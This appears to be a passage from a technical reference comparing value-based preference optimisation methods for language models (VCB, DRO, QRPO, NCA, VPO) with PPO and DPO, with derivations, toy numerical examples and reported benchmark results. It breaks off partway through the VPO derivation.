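# Value-based preference optimisation for language models, compared with PPO and DPO

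## How PPO and DPO train on preferences, and what "value" adds

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers to prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

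Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are the usual reference points for value-based methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring choices more likely. DPO skips the scoring and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Value-based methods train on a numerical estimate of how good a finished or unfinished answer is. "Value" here means a forecast of reward, not moral values.

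### The objective that PPO and DPO share

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule a policy, written $\pi$. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and the reward score $r(x,y)$ is a single number for a complete answer. Training looks for the policy that maximises

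$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward score of the policy's own answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which is a strength $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward scores are accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

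This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, gives each answer a probability equal to the reference model's probability times the exponentiated reward, divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add to one. For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi=\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

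As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Australia", $\beta=1$, and the reference model can give only three answers, each two tokens long (counting each word as one token).

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward score | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 0.25 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.53 |
| It's Sydney | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
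| Not sure | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.46$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 lets the policy move further from the reference model, which raises the share of "It's Canberra" from 0.53 to 0.78.

$Z$ is easy to compute by hand when there are only three answers. A real model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so even short answers are too numerous for any computer to sum over. The formula therefore describes the best policy but gives no practical way to build it. PPO and DPO avoid computing $Z$ in different ways.

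### PPO: score the answers, then reinforce

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the classic pipeline into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and optimise the policy against that reward model.

The reward model needs a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

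$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of 2, as between Canberra and Sydney, means that 88% of people choose Canberra. The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over a dataset of pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Only the gap between scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt would change nothing, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

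In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each completed answer. Every token incurs its own KL penalty, but the reward score arrives only at the last token. This leaves the problem of deciding which tokens in, say, a 200-token answer deserve credit for a high score.

PPO uses a critic, a separate network that predicts the value at each point in an answer, which is the reward expected by the end given the prompt and the text so far. Lambert describes it as an additional copy of the model, often initialised from the reward model, a practice that goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT. The critic learns by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the returns that followed in the sampled answers. Subtracting the prediction from the return gives the advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better a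 token was than the average choice at that point. Most implementations use a smoother version, generalized advantage estimation, which blends prediction errors over several steps.

The policy update comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current policy gives a sampled token, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

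$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the paper's suggested setting, a token with a positive advantage becomes more likely until it reaches 1.2 times its old probability, where the gradient becomes zero. A token with a negative advantage becomes less likely until it falls to 0.8 times its old probability. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient pulls it back. This allows several gradient steps on one batch of answers (Lambert gives one to four as common) without the policy moving too far from the one that generated the batch. In the original tests, on seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 earned a normalised score of 0.82. The same algorithm with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. These tests used small control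 networks, so they show why the clip exists but provide little evidence of how large its effect is on text.

PPO needs a lot of memory because it must hold four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*). The policy and the critic train at the same time, so the critic has to predict the results of a policy that keeps changing, and the policy learns from predictions that are out of date.

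One response is to drop the critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are still policy-gradient methods: they sample answers and raise or lower the probability of each according to its advantage. But they calculate the advantage from the average score of several answers to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the mean score of the other answers from each answer's score. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group held each of the three toy answers once, "It's Canberra" would get an RLOO advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both of its tokens would receive this advantage, since a group average doesn't show which part of an answer was right. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that critic-free methods have become the default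 in reinforcement learning for language models, because a language model can easily sample many answers to one prompt and a full-sized critic needs a lot of memory.

### DPO: make the partition function cancel

DPO starts from the same optimum and runs the formula backwards. Let $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ stand for the log-ratio of an answer, which compares its probability under a policy $\pi$ with its probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms of the expression for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

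$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The optimal policy for any reward function therefore determines that function, except for the term with $Z$, which depends on the prompt but not the answer. In the toy case, the log-ratios of optimal to reference probability are 0.76 for "It's Canberra", −1.24 for "It's Sydney" and −0.24 for "Not sure". Each equals the answer's reward score minus $\log Z$, which is 1.24.

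The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big).$$

The quantity that nobody could compute is gone. What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fit it to the observed preferences exactly as one would fit a reward model:

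$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each DPO gradient step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Training needs only the policy and the reference model, with no sampling, critic or separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert suggests computing the reference model's probabilities over the dataset once, in advance, so that the model can then be removed from memory.

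PPO and DPO thus aim at the same optimum, but they don't necessarily reach the same policy. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the loss can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

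Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of this with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce that policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes and is infinite if the policy can give an answer with zero reference probability. Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can reach through a fitted reward model minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Real language models give almost no text a probability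 of exactly zero, and real datasets hold many thousands of pairs. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the zero, because DPO has no term that acts directly on answers outside its dataset.

### Value, token by token

The toy prompt can show what a method would gain by working with values, because it is small enough to follow one token at a time. The answer opens with either "It's" or "Not", each with reference probability 0.5. The next token after "It's" is "Canberra" or "Sydney", again with probability 0.5 each, and the next token after "Not" is always "sure".

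Each complete answer has a **reward score**: 2 for "It's Canberra", 0 for "It's Sydney" and 1 for "Not sure". The **value** extends this score to unfinished answers by averaging over their possible endings. If the reference model writes the rest, "It's" has a value of 1, the average of 2 and 0. "Not" and the empty answer also have a value of 1. The **action value**, written $Q$, is the value after a particular next token is added. After "It's", the action value of "Canberra" is 2 and that of "Sydney" is 0. The **advantage** of a token is its action value minus the value before that token, so "Canberra" has an advantage of +1, "Sydney" has −1, and the opening token "It's" has 0.

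By these numbers the two openings are equally good. Yet the optimal policy in the table opens with "It's" about 61% of the time. The averages miss something: a policy that has improved will not pick between Canberra and Sydney by coin toss. The **soft value** takes account of this by averaging exponentiated rewards under the reference model and then taking the logarithm:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

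where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ a possible next token, and $Q(s,a)$ the soft value of the text after adding that token, or the reward score if the answer is then complete.

| Text so far | Value under the reference model | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| It's | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| It's Canberra | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| It's Sydney | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A soft value is the expected reward the optimal policy can still get from a given point, minus the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. After "It's", the optimal policy chooses "Canberra" 88% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.76 and a KL penalty of 0.33, so the soft value is 1.43.

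The soft value of the empty answer is 1.24, which equals $\log Z$. In general, the soft value of the prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also interpret the term this way in the DPO paper and use it to explain some of PPO's instability. The term doesn't affect which policy is best, but leaving it out can make the policy gradient very noisy, and a value function learned to supply it can be hard to train.

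In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to single tokens. At the optimum, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the change in soft value at that token plus any reward given there. In the toy case, "It's" contributes 0.19 (from 1.24 to 1.43) and "Canberra" 0.57 (from 1.43 to 2), for a total of 0.76, the figure found earlier for the whole answer. On this reading, a model trained with DPO already contains an estimate of value at every token.

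The accuracy of DPO's token-level estimates depends on the data. If the data covered every possible answer, the token-level estimates would follow from the answer-level ones. But a preference dataset usually holds two answers per prompt. For each pair, the DPO loss constrains only the difference between two sums over whole answers. The division of each sum among tokens depends on what the network generalises from other prompts. Labels that record only which answer is better also leave out how much better it is. Value-based methods try to fill these gaps, though they don't all address the same one.

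### Three meanings of "value-based"

In textbook reinforcement learning, a value-based method learns values and derives its policy from them, for example by always choosing the action with the highest $Q$. PPO also uses values, but it is classed as an actor-critic method because it trains an explicit policy alongside them. Papers on preference optimisation use "value-based" more loosely, in at least three senses.

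**The size of reward scores.** Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, call DPO and its relatives "order-based" because their training labels indicate which answer is better but not by how much. They trace this loss of information to the substitution step in the derivation above, which eliminates the reward along with the partition function $Z$. Their method, value-based calibration, instead subtracts the optimal policy's equation for one answer from its equation for another, which cancels $Z$ but keeps the difference in reward as a training target. Here "value" means the reward score of a finished answer, not a forecast about unfinished text.

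In this reference, "value" on its own has its reinforcement learning meaning, **the value of an unfinished answer**. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), from Huang and colleagues, trains a value model, freezes it, and then trains the policy. Other methods fit soft values with losses built on the Bellman equation, which relates the value at one token to the value at the next.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fits rewards to preferences with a DPO-style loss, but adds a term for the value that the best policy could achieve under those rewards. The sign of this term determines whether training leans towards optimism or pessimism about rewards that the data leave uncertain.

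The three senses of "value" do not correspond to three ways of updating the policy. Like DPO, value-based calibration and value-incentivized preference optimisation are direct methods, meaning that they minimise an ordinary loss on given answers and use no policy gradient. Many of the Bellman-based methods are also direct, but some leave the language model unchanged and use a separate value network to steer its token choices during generation. DVPO keeps PPO's clipped update and changes only the source of the advantage.

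Direct methods can still use a reward model. Value-based calibration needs one to score its training answers, and DPO users often use one to label new pairs. The source of the training answers is a separate choice. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are on-policy, so they learn from answers the current policy has just written, while DPO is off-policy by default and learns from answers written beforehand by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Comparing a value-based method with DPO may therefore mean changing the loss, the labels and the source of the answers at once.

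## Training the policy to match reward scores

Mao and colleagues compared value-based calibration (VCB) with DPO, training both on answers that the starting model had written and a single reward model had scored. DPO used only which answer in each pair scored higher, while VCB used the scores themselves and trained the policy to match the gaps between its log-ratios to the gaps between the scores.

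### The VCB loss

VCB and DPO start from the same equation, which holds at the optimum for every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

Where DPO puts this equation into the Bradley–Terry formula, Mao and colleagues write it for two answers and subtract:

$$\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

$Z$ cancels, as in DPO, but the difference in rewards stays. The remaining steps are to put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, divide the reward gap by the spread of scores for that prompt, and penalise the squared error:

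$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VCB}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_2)-\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward scores across the answers to the prompt. Dividing by it is equivalent to using a KL penalty of strength $\beta\,\mathrm{sd}(x)$, so VCB's optimum differs from that of PPO and DPO at the same $\beta$. VCB divides by it to stabilise training when reward ranges vary from prompt to prompt. However, this preserves the relative sizes of reward gaps only within a prompt, not between prompts. If the answers to one prompt are almost equally good and only noise in the reward model separates them, VCB scales that noise up to the size of real differences between answers to other prompts.

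VCB training begins as PPO does, with supervised fine-tuning and a reward model. The fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model, writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The policy then trains on every pair of these answers. Mao and colleagues used 8 answers per prompt for dialogue, which gives 28 pairs, and 16 for summarisation, which gives 120. VCB is off-policy because all the sampling happens before the policy trains. The team chose this approach because their computing power was limited and software that speeds up text generation is hard to use with a model whose weights keep changing.

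The paper sets $\beta$ to 0.05, so two answers whose scores differ by one standard deviation have a target log-ratio gap of 20. To reach that target, the policy must change their relative probability by a factor of nearly 500 million. Over a 200-token answer, the gap is only 0.1 per token, but a single pass through the data may still leave the policy well short of the target. In that case, the loss matters more for the direction and relative speed of the updates than for the policy they would eventually produce.

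### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and $\beta=0.5$.

| Answer | Reward score | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.328 | 0.09 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.005 | −3.71 |

The target log-ratio gap is 0.2 between A and B, and 4.0 between A and C. Each is the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so the scores alone are enough to compute the targets. If the sample contains each answer once, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.92, and dividing by it changes the targets slightly, to 0.22 and 4.35. Multiplying all three scores by ten would raise the original targets to 2 and 40 but would not change the normalised ones.

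VCB gives responses with similar scores similar changes in probability from the reference model, but their final probabilities can still differ. A ends up twice as probable as B, mainly because the reference model already favoured it.

With 120 pairs per prompt, many pairs soon come close to their targets, and a plain average would give these easy pairs most of the weight. Mao and colleagues therefore combine the losses $\ell_{ij}$ of the pairs for each prompt with a log-sum-exp:

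$$\lambda\log\sum_{i\le j}e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}.$$

The gradient of this expression is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual pairs, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}$. A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the worst-fitting pair, and a large one makes the weights more equal. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the paper's setting of $\lambda=0.2$ would give 91% of the weight to the pair A–C, 9% to B–C and almost none to A–B, whose gap is already close to its target. The exact value of $\lambda$ made almost no difference in the paper's tests. Switching to a plain average did not lower the win rate when a reward model was the judge, but lowered it markedly when GPT-4 was.

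### Does DPO discard the size of a preference?

Mao and colleagues object that order-based methods treat a narrow win like a wide one. Whether this is true of DPO depends on its labels. Let $p$ be the share of labels in which A beats B, and $g$ the log-ratio gap between them. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta g).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\beta g$ is $\sigma(\beta g)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta g)=p$.

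If a reward model's ranking supplies the labels and A ranks above both B and C, then $p=1$ for A against B and for A against C. No finite gap satisfies $\sigma(\beta g)=1$, so the DPO loss pushes both gaps upwards indefinitely, with equal force at the start of training. The objection therefore applies to Mao and colleagues' DPO baseline, which trained on exactly this kind of pair.

Human labels are noisier, but the noise carries information about the size of the score gaps. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B in 52.5% of comparisons and A beats C in 88.1%. The DPO loss is then lowest at $\beta g=0.1$ for the first pair and $\beta g=2.0$ for the second. These values correspond to log-ratio gaps of 0.2 and 4.0, the same as VCB's targets before normalisation. A reward model trained on human pairs learns the size of its score gaps from the same frequencies.

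This equivalence holds only with unlimited data. Distinguishing 52.5% from 50% with 95% confidence would take about 1,600 comparisons of A and B. Preference datasets often hold one label per pair, so DPO has to infer the frequencies from similar pairs. A reward model has to do the same, but once trained it can give graded scores to any number of new answers. Converting those scores into wins and losses discards the size of the difference between them. DPO could keep this information by using $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ as a fractional label.

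Training on reward scores doesn't guarantee a better policy than DPO's. VCB beat DPO in Mao and colleagues' own tests, but Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found no such advantage for REBEL, a similar method that also fits reward gaps by squared error but, unlike VCB, doesn't divide them by the spread. They used one reward model both to rank DPO's pairs and to supply REBEL's scores, and gave the two methods the same tuning budget. They tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, using AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an automated judge. After a correction for answer length, DPO's win rate was 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points higher in three of the four combinations, and REBEL's was 0.1 points higher in the fourth. On LeetCode programming problems, DPO's solutions passed 30.2% of test cases on average and REBEL's passed 26.1%.

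REBEL's one advantage was that its policy showed much less bias towards long answers than DPO's. The reward model had been trained to resist this common bias. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the scores keep this correction, but that converting them into wins and losses removes it.

### Direct Reward Optimisation: one answer and a learned value

VCB needs at least two scored answers to each prompt. Records of real use often hold only one, perhaps with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. With a single answer there is nothing to subtract, so $Z$ remains in the equation. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose learning it. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network $V$ that gives one number per prompt, and minimises

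$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

At the optimum, $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, the soft value of the prompt, which is 0.86 in the three-answer example. Subtracting it from the scores and dividing by $\beta$ gives the log-ratios in the table. Without $V$, B would have a target log-ratio of 1.8 and so a probability of 0.3 × 6.05, which is greater than one.

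$V$ resembles the baseline that PPO's critic provides. When the current policy writes the answers, subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average policy gradient. But DRO learns from answers that another model wrote, so removing or replacing $V$ changes the average gradient and biases the result.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and value are the only pair that minimises the loss, provided the data cover every answer the reference model can give. The proof relies on probabilities adding to one, which leaves only one possible value for each prompt. A dataset with one answer per prompt falls far short of that coverage. If the data contained only answer A, a value of 1.0 with A's probability at 50% would give zero loss, and so would a value of 0.7 with A at 91%. In practice, then, the value network has to use other prompts to estimate how good an answer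 a given prompt usually gets. Richemond and colleagues' bound on the error in the policy's log-probabilities is proportional to the error in $V$ and inversely proportional to $\beta$, so the same error in $V$ can cause a larger error in the policy when the KL penalty is weak.

VCB can be seen as DRO with the value solved for, which is possible only when a prompt has more than one answer. For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average of $r-\beta h$ over the answers in the data. Substituting this average into the loss leaves the variance of $r-\beta h$ among answers to the same prompt. Estimating that variance from two answers gives VCB's squared difference, up to a constant factor and without the division by the spread. Replacing the reward gap with a fixed preference label then gives the loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. OREO, a method for reasoning tasks,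 instead learns a value at every token.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, with a PaLM 2 model as judge. In a short training run on the smaller model, training with separate policy and value networks won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model, against 55.5% with a single shared network. Using one value for a whole batch of prompts instead of one per prompt lowered the win rate from 76.6% to 72.1%.

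The main baseline was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. DRO beat it in 63.4% of comparisons on the smaller model and 57.5% on the larger one. DRO was trained on the scores themselves, while KTO was trained only on whether each score was above the batch average, so the results partly reflect the difference in labels. The experiments did not include PPO or DPO.

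### Estimating the partition function instead of learning it

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, make three objections to DRO: learning a value from another model's answers is noisy; training the policy and value together is unstable, because errors in one affect the other; and DRO supervises the policy only relative to the reference model. The last objection also applies to their replacement, Reward Partitioning Optimization, which fits the same log-ratio to the same reference model. As for instability, Richemond and colleagues found that DRO's win rate against the starting model stayed between 73.7% and 79.1% as they varied the learning rates fiftyfold.

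Reward Partitioning Optimization drops the value network and estimates $Z$ from the answers $y_j$ that the dataset holds for each prompt:

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}.$$

The target for the policy's log-ratio on each answer is then $r(x,y)/\beta-\log\hat Z(x)$. $\hat Z$ is exact only if the dataset contains every possible answer. Otherwise the sum is too small, and the targets assign all of the probability to the answers in the dataset. With only B and C in the data, B's target probability is 98.5% and C's is 1.5%, compared with 32.8% and 0.5% at the true optimum. With only C, the reward appears in both terms of the target and cancels, so C's target probability is 100% even though it is the worst answer. The method is therefore poorly suited to the one-answer setting for which Faye and colleagues propose it. They acknowledge that the estimate depends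 on how well the dataset covers good answers.

Faye and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has several answers to many of its prompts. On Flan-T5 models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, it beat their version of DRO in 83–85% of comparisons with a Mistral model as judge, and in 65–75% with a Llama model. But it beat the starting model at nearly the same rates, which suggests that their DRO had barely improved on the starting model. In Richemond and colleagues' tests at a similar size, DRO had won 78.9% of comparisons with its starting model. The method's lead over DRO may therefore be largely due to a weak baseline. Faye and colleagues did not test DPO.

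Alternatively, $Z$ can in principle be estimated by sampling, because it equals the mean of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers from the reference model. But rare high scores dominate this mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples.

Their solution is to change the reward. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original scores, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model's answers, as long as ties are rare. The partition function then has an exact formula:

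$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

Because $Z$ is known, each answer has its own target, so training needs neither a second answer for comparison nor a value network. At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so QRPO makes an answer more probable if it scores higher than about 77% of the reference model's answers, and less probable otherwise.

In the same experiments as REBEL, QRPO's length-corrected win rate was 2.3 to 10.4 points above DPO's in three of the four combinations and level with it in the fourth. On LeetCode, QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases, against DPO's 30.2%. The size of reward gaps probably doesn't explain these gains, because converting rewards to quantiles discards it. In the three-answer example, A, B and C have quantiles of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, so the near-tie between A and B becomes a wider gap than the one between B and C. On one of the two chat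 datasets, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, which reduces the reward to 0 or 1. The gains more likely come from QRPO setting a separate target for each answer, whereas DPO and REBEL constrain only the difference between two answers.

### Noise-contrastive alignment: several scored answers at once

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from datasets that hold several scored answers per prompt. Their first method, InfoNCA, treats training as a classification problem. Imagine that one of $K$ answers came from the optimal policy and the others from the reference model. The scores determine how likely each answer is to be the one from the optimal policy, and these probabilities serve as soft labels:

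$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log\frac{e^{\beta h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta h_j}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the policy's log-ratio for answer $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the labels favour the highest score. With $\alpha=1$, the labels for A, B and C are 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. The loss is lowest when the log-ratio gaps are 0.2 and 4.0, the same as VCB's targets before normalisation. With two answers, the loss at $\alpha=1$ is the DPO loss with the fractional labels described earlier. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the higher-scoring answer's label approaches 1, and the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

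The default in Chen and colleagues' experiments, $\alpha=0.01$, is close to that limit. They used UltraFeedback data, in which GPT-4 rates four answers per prompt from 0 to 10. With this default, a lead of 0.1 points gives the better of two answers more than 99.99% of the label. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, while DPO, trained on only two of the four answers, scored 7.34. Most of that gain probably comes from the additional answers, not from the size of the reward gaps. Human raters preferred InfoNCA to this DPO model 56.9% of the time, and preferred another DPO model, trained on the best answer paired with each of the other three, 58.1% of the time.

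InfoNCA shares DPO's weakness that the probability of even the best answer can fall during training. The companion method, NCA, considers one answer at a time and asks whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma(\beta h_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\beta h_i)\Big].$$

The left-hand term raises an answer's probability and the right-hand term lowers it. At the start of training, an answer becomes more probable if its soft label is above the average of $1/K$. The loss is lowest at $\beta h_i=\log(Kq_i)$, which sets a target value of $h_i$ for each answer as well as the differences between answers. The highest-scoring answer's target probability is never below its reference probability.

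Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on preference pairs for reasoning tasks, without reward scores. NCA raised the probability of the preferred answers, while DPO lowered it. Across eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 24.5% before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. The corresponding averages for the larger Mixtral 8×7B model were 56.3%, 50.1% and 57.9%.

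## Adding a value term to the DPO loss

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) and Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD) keep DPO's training pairs and add a term to its loss. Unlike most of the methods above, they need no reward scores. VPO's term is the soft value of the prompt, which makes the policy more or less likely to give answers that the pairs barely cover. TVKD's term comes from a larger model and changes the margin by which a small model must separate the two answers in a pair.

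### Optimism and pessimism

A preference dataset rarely determines a single reward function. Suppose the labels rank answer A above answer B, and a third answer, C, was never compared with either. A reward function that ranks C at the top fits these labels as well as one that ranks it at the bottom.

Which function to prefer depends on whether more labels will be collected. If labellers will judge the policy's next answers, optimism makes sense, because the policy can try C on the assumption that it is good and new labels can correct any mistake. With a fixed dataset, nothing will correct the mistake, so pessimism is safer. Reinforcement learning methods usually put a confidence interval around each estimated reward and act on the upper end to be optimistic or the lower end to be pessimistic. Cen and colleagues consider such intervals too hard to compute for a language model, so they bias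 the reward function instead.

Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest score that any policy can reach on the KL-regularised objective if the reward function is $r$. It equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the soft value of the prompt, averaged over prompts. VPO fits the reward by minimising

$$\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs, $\alpha$ is a positive weight, and $s$ is $+1$ for optimism and $-1$ for pessimism. Among reward functions that fit the pairs about equally well, optimism favours one under which the best policy would do well. Pessimism favours one under which even the best policy would do badly.

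### From a reward loss to a policy loss

Adding 10 to every reward leaves $\ell(r)$ unchanged but raises $J^*(r)$ by 10, so the optimistic version of this objective could improve forever without the model learning anything. VPO prevents this by choosing a fixed distribution over answers, the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and requiring the average reward of its answers to be zero, though any other constant would work equally well.

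The rest of the derivation uses the same equation as DPO. For every answer, the reward equals $\beta h_\pi(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy for that reward. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's answers makes the left side zero, which gives

$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[h_{\pi}(x,y)\big].$$

Substituting this into the objective, and writing the rewards in $\ell(r)$ as log-ratios as DPO does, leaves a loss on the policy alone:

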